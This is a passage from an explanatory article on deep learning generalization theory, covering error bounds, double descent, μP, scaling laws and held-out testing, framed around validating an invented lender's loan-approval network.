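Guessing among ten classes gives a 90% error rate. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels, though nobody had tuned its settings for the task. Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on true labels. The networks even fitted images of pure noise.

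Both runs used the same set of possible networks, training method and pictures, and only the labels differed. Any measure that depends only on what the runs shared has the same value for a network that generalises and for one that has learned nothing, so it cannot explain the difference. This rules out the VC dimension; Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels; and uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training case can change the training method's output.

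Regularization, the name for techniques that push training towards simpler models, does not make the classical explanation work either. Zhang and colleagues found that these techniques helped, but that the networks still generalised without them. On ImageNet, the unregularized network classified 59.8% of new pictures correctly, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing.

The Inception network that could memorise noise also classified 86% of new pictures correctly when trained on true labels, so the experiment doesn't show that networks merely memorise. It also casts no doubt on testing with new cases, which exposed the failure at once. Nor does it rule out measures that depend on the labels or on the particular network that training produced.

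If someone shuffled the outcomes among the lender's 200,000 loans, its network might well learn them all anyway.

### Double descent

Counting parameters also leads to the wrong prediction about how error changes with model size. In many experiments, error on new cases falls as the model grows, rises, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent. The traditional view predicts only the first fall and the rise, which it attributes to the model starting to fit noise.

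It doesn't take a neural network to produce it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it with linear regression, using inputs that are each the true answer plus random noise. Suppose there are 100 training cases, and that both the answers and the noise have a variance of 1. When several sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, the method picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. The usual least-squares formulas then give roughly these average squared errors on new cases:

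| Number of inputs | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 0.12 |
| 98 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Always guessing the average answer would score 1.0, so the regression with 98 inputs is worthless. It has nearly as many weights as cases, which leaves little freedom in how to fit the data, and matching the noise requires large weights. With 1,000 inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The set with the smallest weights spreads the fit over all the inputs, so most of the noise cancels out.

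The example favours large models because every extra input brings new information, whereas widening a network adds parameters but no data. Even so, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, found the same hump in the error when they trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 at widths from 1 to 32 times the starting size, with up to 20% of the labels randomised. The error peaked near the width at which the network could just fit its training data. They traced the peak to the final layer, which made poor use of what the earlier layers had computed, even though those layers improved steadily with width.

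The classical bound gets worse with every added parameter, including throughout the second descent, where adding parameters lowers test error. A validator shouldn't reject the lender's network merely because it has five parameters for every training loan.

### Why a smaller set of models may not help

Training never reaches most of the 2^32,000,000 possible networks, so one could try to cover only those that training on real data is likely to produce. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that this can fail however far one shrinks the set.

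The bound above relies on uniform convergence, which means that training and true error are close for every model in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter built an example in which uniform convergence fails. The data are points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other, in a high-dimensional space, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. A trained network gets nearly all new points right. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points are just as plausible a sample as the originals, yet the network gets nearly all of them wrong.

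A uniform convergence bound has to hold for nearly every plausible sample, paired with every network that training is likely to produce. Here, one of these networks has a true error near zero but an error near 100% on one of these samples. The bound must be at least as large as that difference, so it is close to 1 even though the network generalises well.

The example shows that even a very careful choice of H doesn't guarantee a useful bound. It is artificial, so it doesn't prove that bounds of this kind fail on loans or photographs, but it has pushed researchers towards bounds that work differently.

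### Bounds that reward simple models

Those who defend learning theory reply that it never required treating all models alike. Before seeing any data, someone can assign each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. This set of weights is the prior. The proof then gives each model its own share of the permitted risk, P(h) × δ, where the earlier version gave every model an equal share. The rest of the algebra is the same:

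gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With equal weights, this is the old bound. If the weights instead favour models with short descriptions, a model whose compressed file takes C bits gets a weight of roughly 2^(−C). Then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C × ln 2 + 2 ln C, so the bound on the gap depends on how far the trained network compresses rather than on how many networks training might have produced. Wilson's procedure is to train the network by any method, measure its training error and the size of its stored file, and put both numbers into the formula.

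Suppose the lender's network misclassifies 8% of its training loans. Predicting repayment every time gives an error rate of about 20%, so a bound on the network's error is useful to the lender only if it is below that rate. The bound must therefore exceed the training error by less than about 12 percentage points. To get a bound that low, the developers would have to compress the network from four megabytes to about one kilobyte without raising its training error.

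Researchers have come close to a useful guarantee on easy tasks by compressing the network. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converted into changes to all the weights. They then rounded and compressed those numbers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they got a network down to 0.38 kilobytes and proved that its error was at most 11.6%. When they shuffled the labels on CIFAR-10, the networks that fitted the data could no longer be compressed, and the bound rose to 100%. Unlike the VC dimension, the bound therefore distinguishes networks trained on real labels from those fitted to shuffled ones.

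PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single model to a distribution of models, Q. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the prior, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, Q can spread across all of them and the penalty is smaller. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained such a distribution to minimize the bound itself. They got meaningful bounds for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. On a two-class version of MNIST, the bound on the error was about 17% and the measured error was about 2.5%. The guarantee applied to a network with random noise in its weights, which is not the kind a bank would deploy.

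Lotfi and colleagues' error bounds were weaker on harder tasks, at 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. Four years earlier, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) had reported the first bounds for networks of practical size, but described them as far from tight. An ImageNet bound of 93.5% is better than guessing, which is wrong 99.9% of the time, but it is too weak to justify approving a model.

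Lotfi and colleagues also reported a much better figure for CIFAR-10, 16.6%. To get it, they trained a network on part of the data, used the result as the prior, and computed the bound on the rest. Nearly all the learning happened on the first part, which the bound does not cover. Wilson, a co-author, cites the figure as a sign of how tight these bounds can be, but in the 2022 paper he and his colleagues concluded that it was little more than an ordinary check on held-out data.

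Language models need a different scale because they predict the next token (a word or part of one) and their loss can exceed 1. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) measures loss in nats per token, where a loss of L means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−L). Guessing evenly among all tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of about 11 nats, so any bound above that is vacuous. The models' training loss is around 2 nats. The bound combines that loss with penalties for the model's size and the variation in its losses, and it gets tighter as models and their training data grow together.

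### Wilson's case that nothing needs rethinking

Wilson argues more broadly that memorising noise and double descent also occur outside deep learning, and that both are consistent with decades-old theory. The running example is a polynomial with far more terms than it needs and a penalty on each term that rises with its power. The polynomial fits a straight line to points that lie near one, but uses the high powers to fit pure noise exactly. It can represent almost anything, but the penalty favours simple solutions, a combination Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. Wilson argues that these behaviours are no more reason to rethink generalization for networks than for this polynomial.

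Some of the evidence comes from the opposing camp. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the expanded version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST perfectly with a Gaussian kernel method, a much older technique with no hidden layers to train, and it misclassified only 1.2% of new digits. Wilson complains, however, that they gave PAC-Bayes bounds a single sentence.

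Wilson is right on the narrow question. The random-label experiments refuted theories based on the size of the set a model is chosen from, but not theories based on the model's own simplicity. Under the surviving theorem, a network that fits its data and compresses well will generalise, but the theorem doesn't explain why training on loans or photographs should find such networks. Wilson calls the tendency of larger networks to find simpler solutions a "fascinating open question", and lists the ability to learn useful representations of data among the things that set networks apart.

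Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, doubt that the compression bounds explain even as much as Wilson thinks. They split Lotfi and colleagues' bound into the training error of the compressed network and the penalty for its size. The penalty barely changed with the amount of training data and was about the same for MNIST and the harder CIFAR-10. The training error was large and tracked the compressed network's error on new cases. Most of the bound's apparent success therefore came from the training error that compression had added.

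They also found that many other measures are easy to change by accident. The path norm, which adds up the products of weights along every route through a network, is among the more respected. With one popular training algorithm and a small training set, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000, while the network's error hardly changed. A validator who accepted such a number as evidence would be assessing the developers' choice of training settings.

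### The tightest bounds so far

Two papers from 2026 have narrowed the gap for ordinary networks, without added noise or compression. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) train a second model that is easier to certify and count how often it disagrees with the original network on unlabeled cases. The original network's error can't exceed the second model's error plus the rate of disagreement, and they put an upper limit on each.

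Göring and colleagues divide the training data into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one part. For each picture left out, they find the training pictures that the network represents most similarly in its last hidden layer, and check how often those neighbours have the right label. They add the rates at which the extra network disagrees with the neighbours and with the full network, each with an allowance for chance.

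| Bound | Data | Proved limit on error | Measured error | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | about 17% | about 2.5% | Network with random noise in its weights |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | 11.6% | about 1% | Compressed network |
| Older bound based on the size of the weights, as Bazinet and colleagues computed it | CIFAR-10 | 3.8 × 10²¹ % | 5.8% | Ordinary network |
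| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | 5.8% | Ordinary network |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 4.3% | Ordinary network |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 44.6% | 19.4% | Ordinary network |

This is progress, but the best limits are still two to three times the measured error. They also rely on held-out data. In Bazinet and colleagues' tightest version, the second model trains on a random subset of the data and is tested on the rest. When they certified the second model through compression instead, the limit was 35.1%, and with PAC-Bayes it was 28.1%. Göring and colleagues place their proof in the hold-out tradition. A validator with labelled cases that the network never saw can get a better guarantee with less work by counting the network's mistakes on them.

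These bounds may still be useful for diagnosis. Göring and colleagues can tell whether a network performs badly because it represents the cases poorly or because its training is unstable. That might help the lender's developers improve the network, but it wouldn't settle whether to approve it.

### What a limit on average error leaves out

Even if someone proved that the lender's network has a true error of at most 13%, which would be an excellent bound, most of the validator's questions would remain unanswered.

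A low average error can hide complete failure on a small group. If 2% of applicants run farms and the network gets every one of them wrong, farms add only two percentage points to the overall error. The bound also doesn't distinguish between two networks with the same error rate, even if one relies on collateral and the other on a quirk in how one branch fills in its forms. A short description doesn't rule out reliance on such a quirk, because a rule like "refuse anyone from branch 12" is also short.

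The assumptions behind the bounds are a bigger problem for a lender, and a tighter theorem wouldn't fix it. The bounds that could apply to its network require future cases to come from the same source as the data used to calculate them, and records of approved loans alone don't meet that condition. These bounds also require the cases to be independent, but loans made in the same economy tend to default together. The language-model bound allows for dependence between tokens, but the others don't allow for any dependence. Two hundred thousand loans from one long expansion therefore contain much less evidence about a recession than the same number of independent loans would.

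Göring and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on their result. It bounds classification error under stated assumptions, but they say it does not certify fairness, privacy, robustness or safe deployment.

### Bounds in aircraft certification

Aviation regulators have more reason than most to want a mathematical guarantee, since testing alone cannot confirm the very low failure rates they require. In 2020 EASA published a study with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing neural networks for aircraft. Using a camera-based landing aid as an example, they explained how generalization bounds could form part of a safety argument, but recognised that the bounds then available for large networks were too loose to support it. The argument had to rest largely on representative data and separate tests.

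EASA returned to the question in MLEAP, a research project that a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis completed in 2024. Its review of generalization methods reached much the same practical conclusion, that theoretical bounds can supplement measurements on well-chosen data but can't replace them for complex networks. The results of 2026 don't change that, because a proved limit of 12.4% on small photographs is far from what an aircraft maker needs, and even a much lower limit would hold only for the runways, weather and light that the data represent.

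## What current theories explain and where researchers disagree

Some deep learning theorists work on bounds on error. Others study what a network learns first in training, how its behaviour changes with size, and what separately trained networks have in common. They have several partial theories, and engineers already rely on a few of the results. The theorists disagree about which of these theories, if any, will become a general one.

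Simon and colleagues give the broadest survey of the field, though they also advocate for it. In April 2026 the 14 researchers proposed the name "learning mechanics" for a physics-like theory of training, and they revised their survey in November. They compare the theory to the physics of gases, in which pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law even though nobody can track every molecule. Learning mechanics would likewise ignore individual weights and predict averages, such as the loss (the error score that training reduces), precisely enough that an experiment could prove the predictions wrong.

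Such predictions would help a validator judge whether developers trained a network competently, but they would not show which patterns the network relies on.

### A network simple enough to solve

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the fixed function f in each node. It can only compute a linear formula, as linear regression does, but it learns the formula differently because the weights in its layers multiply each other.

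Take one pattern in the data, such as the lower default rate of property-backed loans, and let s be its true strength. A two-layer network with one weight in each layer, a and b, gives the pattern a strength of u = ab, and its error is ½(s − ab)². If the training program takes very small steps, the weights change at these rates, where t is training time:

da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u)

If a and b start out equal (balanced), they stay equal, so a² and b² both equal u. The product rule then gives:

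du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is tiny, the right-hand side is tiny too, and the network learns slowly. Learning speeds up as u grows, then slows as u approaches s. Solving the equation gives the time at which a network that started at u₀ has learned half the pattern:

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

The table uses a starting value of 0.001. For comparison, it includes a single-layer network with one weight w, which follows dw/dt = s − w.

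| True strength of the pattern | Half learned at, two layers | Half learned at, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 22.98 | 0.68 |

The one-layer network learns every pattern at the same pace, while the two-layer network learns strong patterns first and weak ones much later. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a full linear network with many patterns splits into separate equations like this one if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable and the starting weights line up with the patterns.

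Learning strong patterns before weak ones could help a network generalise. If the real relationships in the data are strong and the accidental ones weak, developers can stop training after the network has learned the real ones but before it learns much of the accidental ones. At t = 6, the two-layer network has learned 99% of the pattern of strength 1 and 3% of the pattern of strength 0.1. Simon and colleagues call this benefit a hypothesis, but they report that ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

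The lender's validator could turn this into a test. A pattern's strength depends partly on how many cases it affects, so the network would probably learn a rule that matters only for farms, which make up 2% of applicants, late in training. The developers can save copies of the network during training and measure each copy's error on farm loans. If that error was still falling when they stopped, they stopped too early for farms. The equation gives a reason to run the test, but the evidence comes from the measured errors. The equation also gives no protection against a strong but bad pattern. If a quirk in one branch's forms predicts default well, the network will learn it early.

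### Very wide networks

Another way to simplify a network is to treat its layers as infinitely wide. This assumption has become more realistic as real layers have grown. Imbue (2026), an AI company that interviewed Simon and Kunin, notes that such approximations are now meaningful at widths of 10,000.

Theorists found two different limits for infinitely wide networks, depending on how they scale the output. Suppose the last layer adds up contributions from N nodes and multiplies the total by 1/√N. To change the output by 1, each contribution has to change by only about 1/√N, because N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. With 10,000 nodes, that is 0.01. If the multiplier is 1/N instead, each contribution has to change by about 1.

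In the 1/√N limit, the hidden layers' weights therefore hardly change. The network keeps its initial features, the quantities its hidden layers compute from the raw inputs, and learns only how to combine them. In the 1/N limit, the features change to suit the data. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with only 200 nodes shows the same difference when a single number multiplying its output is changed. With a multiplier of 30, the network's error fell while its weights barely changed, whereas with a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions in the data that determined the answer.

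Fixed-feature networks would be a gift to validators, because theorists can solve them. Such a network's behaviour depends on a measure of similarity between cases, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much each parameter, at its starting value, affects the score of case x. Two applicants are similar if the same small changes to the parameters would move both their scores. After training on squared error, the network scores a new applicant using the applicant's similarity to each past borrower and those borrowers' outcomes. A validator could write down the similarity measure before training, and theorists can predict the average error on new cases from the structure of the data.

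However, the networks that people want to use mostly learn features, and they often need less data as a result. Researchers once disagreed about how much this matters. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the data scientist Mikhail Belkin hoped that kernels might be able to do everything networks do, including identifying features. Andrea Montanari, a mathematician at Stanford, thought it very easy to find tasks on which networks succeed and every kernel method fails. Simon and colleagues side with Montanari and treat fixed features as unrealistic for most purposes. Language models adapted to a new task with a little extra training may be an exception, since recent evidence suggests that they stay close to the fixed-feature case. Some methods for estimating which training cases influenced a prediction also use the kernel.

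No general theory yet explains which features a nonlinear network learns or how its weights represent them, according to Mainali (2026) in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*. The solvable model has two trainable layers and a target that depends on a single direction in the inputs. At a critical point, groups of hidden weights suddenly line up with that direction, and learning an easy part of the target can help the network learn a harder part. A loan network, by contrast, has dozens of inputs and an unknown number of useful directions. In his slides, *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, the computer scientist Matus Telgarsky puts the same gap at the top of his list of open problems, asking for the exact conditions under which gradient descent learns features.

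### Choosing a learning rate on a small model

Maximal update parameterization (μP), a method that lets engineers reuse a small model's learning rate on a large one, came out of the theory of wide networks.

The scaling method corrects two effects of width. Each node sums one term per node in the previous layer. Because the starting weights are random, these terms partly cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the width. Training pushes the weights in a coordinated direction, so the effect of an update grows in proportion to the width. To compensate, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) uses a version that divides the hidden layers' starting weights by √m and their learning rate by m when a network is m times as wide as the small one. Going from 128 nodes to 1,024 makes m equal to 8, so a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.000125.

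The recipe has limits that a validator should know about:

- Training length matters. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that μP transfers the best peak rate across widths, but that longer runs still need lower rates. It corrects for this with a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long needs half the rate.
- *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that the benefit appears mainly early in training, unless developers also adjust the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights.
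- Settings may not carry over to new data. In one test in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, an image network with settings tuned on a different dataset fitted even its training data poorly.

According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), hyperparameter transfer works well even though the assumptions behind it don't hold, and why it works is an open question. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) notes that the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths covers only linear networks.

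This hardly matters for the invented lender, because a network with one million parameters takes little compute to train and its developers can try dozens of learning rates at full size. μP is more useful to a bank that trains or buys a very large model, because many trial runs at that size would be too expensive. The validator can then accept μP as a sound reason for the choice of learning rate if the small model was trained on similar data and the developers adjusted for the length of training.

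### Laws that nobody has derived

Some of the most reliable knowledge about networks comes from measurement alone. The best-known example is neural scaling laws. As developers increase a network's size, its data or its computing budget, the loss on new cases tends to fall along a power law. For the amount of data D, it looks like this:

loss = c × D^(−α)

The constants c and α come from fitting the curve to results. Suppose the lender's developers train on 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 loans and get error rates of 15%, 13.4% and 12%. Each doubling cuts the error by about a tenth, so a power law would put the error at about 10.7% with 400,000 loans. Scaling laws usually describe the loss, though, and error rates can change less smoothly. The lender could use the estimate to decide whether buying more records is worth the money. The validator could use the same curve to check a retrained network,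 because an error far above the curve probably means there is a fault in the data or training.

The curve can't fall forever, since some borrowers default because of illness or bad luck that no application form records. It also predicts only average error on cases like those already measured, and those cases may not include a recession.

No theory can yet predict the exponent α across realistic settings, so the lender has to measure its own. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations for the exponent, including the number of dimensions in which the data really vary and a power law in how often different skills are useful. They say the network's design and training method may also matter.

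Theorists have made more progress on a law about the path training takes. In a valley where the loss is ½hx², x is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature. The gradient is hx, so one training step with learning rate η moves x to (1 − ηh)x. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than it started. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the loss's sharpest curvature at the network's current weights rises to about 2/η, or 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and then hovers there. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

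Current theories explain quite well why the curvature hovers. Overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, which stops the curvature from rising further. The theories can't yet explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks, or why flatter regions sometimes generalise better. For a validator, a loss that jumps up and down in the training log is not by itself a sign that something went wrong.

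### Whether different networks learn the same thing

If all good networks represented data in much the same way, a validator could learn about one network by studying another. Boaz Barak's essay *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* describes some evidence that they do. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of a network trained with labels, and lost little performance.

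In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow, even those trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared model of reality. They called this the "Platonic representation hypothesis", and found that the better a language model was, the more its internal representations resembled those of vision models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of this apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. They repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures with matching text. One popular measure, linear CKA, compares the overall geometry of two sets of representations. When the representations have many dimensions and there are few examples, it gives a positive score even to unrelated networks. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network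 with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more layers to compare.

To correct for chance, the three researchers shuffled the pairing, so that pictures no longer matched their texts, and measured the similarity again many times. They then took the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceeded and counted only similarity above it:

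corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

When similarity was measured with linear CKA, the correction lowered its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 with a measure that counts how many of each example's ten nearest neighbours the two networks share. Two networks would share only about 1% of those neighbours by chance. Better models are therefore more alike in which examples they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them, and Gröger and colleagues don't know why.

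This is weak support at best for a loan network. The study covered pictures, videos and text, and a table of loan records may behave differently. Two loan networks that place an applicant among the same past borrowers can still draw the line between approval and refusal in different places. The lender's validator can check agreement directly by training the network several times and counting the applicants who get different decisions from different versions.

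### Rival accounts of why networks generalise

None of this fully explains why training tends to find networks that generalise. Several research programmes offer answers, which overlap more than their advocates sometimes admit.

Wilson argues that networks have a soft preference for simple solutions. Others say that training compresses the useful information in the data and discards the rest. Simon and colleagues think both ideas are probably right but incomplete, because nobody has shown how training produces the preference or the compression. It's also unclear whether "simple" should mean the shortest program that computes the same answers, the smallest circuit, or the smallest weights, and these definitions can favour different networks. A validator therefore can't check a developer's statement that the network "prefers simple explanations".

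Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model has two weights, each between −1 and 1. One solution works if the first weight is within 0.01 of zero, whatever the second weight is. Another works only if both weights lie within a circle of radius 0.01. The first solution takes up 1% of the available space and the second about 0.008%, so a random search would find the first solution about 127 times as often.

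The theory measures this with a number λ, the learning coefficient, which is lower for solutions that take up more space. For n training cases, a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of:

n × (average loss) + λ ln n

Suppose one solution for the lender's 200,000 loans has a λ 900 higher than another. The learner will favor the higher-λ solution only if its loss is at least 0.055 lower per loan. With 20,000 loans, the loss would have to be at least 0.45 lower. As data accumulate, the learner can therefore switch suddenly from a simple solution to a complicated one. Some researchers hope to understand training as a series of such switches.

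*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, the introduction to a series of critical essays, argues that classical theory is so broken that a useful replacement will probably have to build on singular learning theory. The main objection is that singular learning theory describes Bayesian learners, while networks learn by gradient descent. In the discussion below another essay, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one defender of the theory conceded that it doesn't explain why gradient descent generalises. It does show that very large models need not generalise badly, and the defender thought knowing this would have spared theorists years of confusion. A critic added that a preference for some solutions is not yet a reason to think they are the right ones. Participants also disagreed about whether the theory's formula, an approximation that improves with more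 data, is accurate for networks with more parameters than training cases. Until researchers settle these points, a validator has no good reason to include a learning coefficient in the validation file.

### The case against a general theory

Writing in about 2022, Barak said he strongly suspected that no full theory of deep learning exists, and that different aspects need different approaches. He reasons that training a large network resembles teaching a student more than fitting a curve. A student who works through calculus exercises gains a skill that is useful elsewhere, benefits from varied practice, and can learn much the same thing from different textbooks. Barak thinks statistical theory, which describes how well a formula fits a population, misses most of these features of learning.

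If Barak is right, a validator will always have to build a case from separate pieces. That is less worrying given that engineers do the same for bridges, using one theory for the steel and another for the soil.

Other critics accept that a theory may come but find little use for the current one. The essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* followed a sceptical review of Simon and colleagues' survey. After more reading, its author gave more credit to research on wide networks, which had progressed cumulatively and made predictions that held up in practice. But μP remained the clearest application, and some would say the only one. The author still thought a theory explaining why networks generalise and which features they learn was "far from established". When a reader objected that μP seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, the author largely agreed.

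Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, criticize which phenomena researchers choose to explain. They find little evidence that several famous ones occur in real applications, including double descent and grokking, the sudden late improvement that Nanda and colleagues studied in modular addition. They would use such cases to test broad theories rather than explain each one separately. Because double descent may not occur in a given application, a developer who cites it to defend an oversized network should show the error at several network sizes on the lender's own data.

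Simon and colleagues reply to several such objections. They answer the complaint that decades of effort have failed by arguing that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that far more people now work on the problem. They concede that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but say that theories of small parts, such as μP and scaling laws, are already useful. They also agree that theorists need to understand the structure of data as well as the training process.

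Their replies make a fair case for continuing the research but help a validator less, because the questions they leave open are close to the ones a validator asks. The November survey lists ten open directions, which these researchers expect a mechanics of learning to resolve within the next decade. These include how to describe natural data, whether training minimises some precise kind of complexity, and in what sense different networks learn similar representations.

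Another open question is how to define the features that a network learns. Researchers who look inside networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers, or that only a few features are active at once. Simon and colleagues hope that theory will show when such assumptions hold. For now, two analysts who disagreed about whether the lender's network contains a "collateral" feature would have no agreed definition to settle the matter.

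### Theorems proved with AI

AI systems have begun to speed up this research. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) proves a conjecture that researchers had been stuck on since 2021. Theorists often study the loss averaged over all possible cases because it is easier to analyse. The paper shows that this average can have no spurious local minima (low points that are not the lowest) while the loss on a finite sample still has them, with a probability that doesn't vanish as the sample grows. In August 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to test the conjecture numerically. The model then proposed a way to count these minima, and separate copies of it developed and checked the proof.

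A validator might also want to know a network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its inputs, because it would give an upper bound on the results of any sensitivity test. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) answers a published question about how hard this constant is to compute for one restricted type of network. Several groups solved the problem with AI at around the same time, and according to the paper, someone with no expertise could have asked a model for the solution.

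*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also used AI in proofs about error bounds for transformers, the design behind most language models. *The Road Taken* (2026) used it in proofs about training at the edge of stability. GPT-5.6 helped prove several theorems about learning for *Relatively Smart II* (2026), but the researchers had to correct substantive flaws in some of its suggestions.

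In most of these projects, people chose the question and the definitions and AI helped with the proof, but that division may not last. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) also used language models to develop simplified models of learning and to formulate hypotheses. Simon and colleagues think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and they expect experts to stay involved. Even so, theorists could soon have many more theorems. Validators will still have to check whether a theorem's assumptions fit their network and data, and that check becomes more important as proofs arrive faster.

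### What a validator can write in the file

For the invented lender, the value of current theory depends on the sentence that the developers want it to support.

| Sentence in the validation file | Support from theory | Evidence the validator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| "We tuned the learning rate on a narrower network and rescaled it." | Good, for similar data and with an adjustment for training length | A few runs at full size with nearby rates |
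| "With twice as many loans, the error should fall to about 10.7%." | A well-tested type of law, with a slope that nobody can derive | Measured errors at several data sizes |
| "The network learned the strongest patterns first." | Proved for simple linear networks and often seen in others | Errors by group at several stages of training |
| "Another good network would treat applicants in the same way." | Weak, and only for which cases count as neighbours | Agreement between retrained networks |
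| "The network relies on collateral and ignores the branch." | None | Tests of this particular network |

An examiner is most likely to ask about the last sentence. The developers can't derive it from any theory of training, even if they have good reasons for the learning rate and the size of the network.

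## What a held-out test proves without any theory

The lender's developers can prove how close their network's measured error rate of 12% is to its true error rate. They need only the number of held-out loans and the number of mistakes, and they don't have to assume anything about how the network makes its predictions.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The proof rests on Hoeffding's inequality, as the classical bound on training error did. For a measured error rate R̂ on n cases and a true rate R, the version that covers misses in both directions is:

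P(|R̂ − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin for 95% confidence:

t = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) ≈ √(3.69 / 2n)

For 20,000 loans, t is 0.0096, or about one percentage point, so the true error rate is between 11% and 13%. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if the lender repeated the test with many fresh samples of 20,000 loans, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

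The margin for the training loans was 740 points, which is too wide to be useful. But the held-out loans had no influence on which network was chosen, so here the inequality has to cover only that network.

The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- Nobody used the test cases to build or choose the model.
- The test cases come from the same source as the cases the model will meet in use.
- The cases are independent, so an error on one makes an error on another no more likely.
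- The score for each case has fixed limits, such as 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error.

The lender doesn't meet the second condition, so the 11% to 13% range applies only to borrowers like those it approved in the past, and only until customers or the economy change.

It is also doubtful that the test cases are independent. Suppose the test loans fall into groups of 100 that share a branch and a year, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.05. The standard correction in survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05, or 5.95. The 20,000 loans then contain about as much information as 3,400 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.4 times as wide. The problem is worse for software that makes a stream of decisions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) counts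 each decision by a car's safety monitor as one test case, but concedes that successive decisions may depend on each other and that independence is at best an approximation.

The fourth condition matters when a bank measures money lost instead of counting mistakes. If the loss on a loan can be anything from zero to $1 million, the margin for 20,000 loans is 0.96% of that range, or $9,600 per loan. That could easily be larger than the average loss.

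Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious, because it has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where chance has the most effect. A validator who counts right and wrong answers can use the binomial distribution, which describes such counts directly, and get a margin about half as wide at an error rate of 12%:

| Held-out cases | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality | Approximate binomial margin at 12% error |
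|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 20,000 | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |
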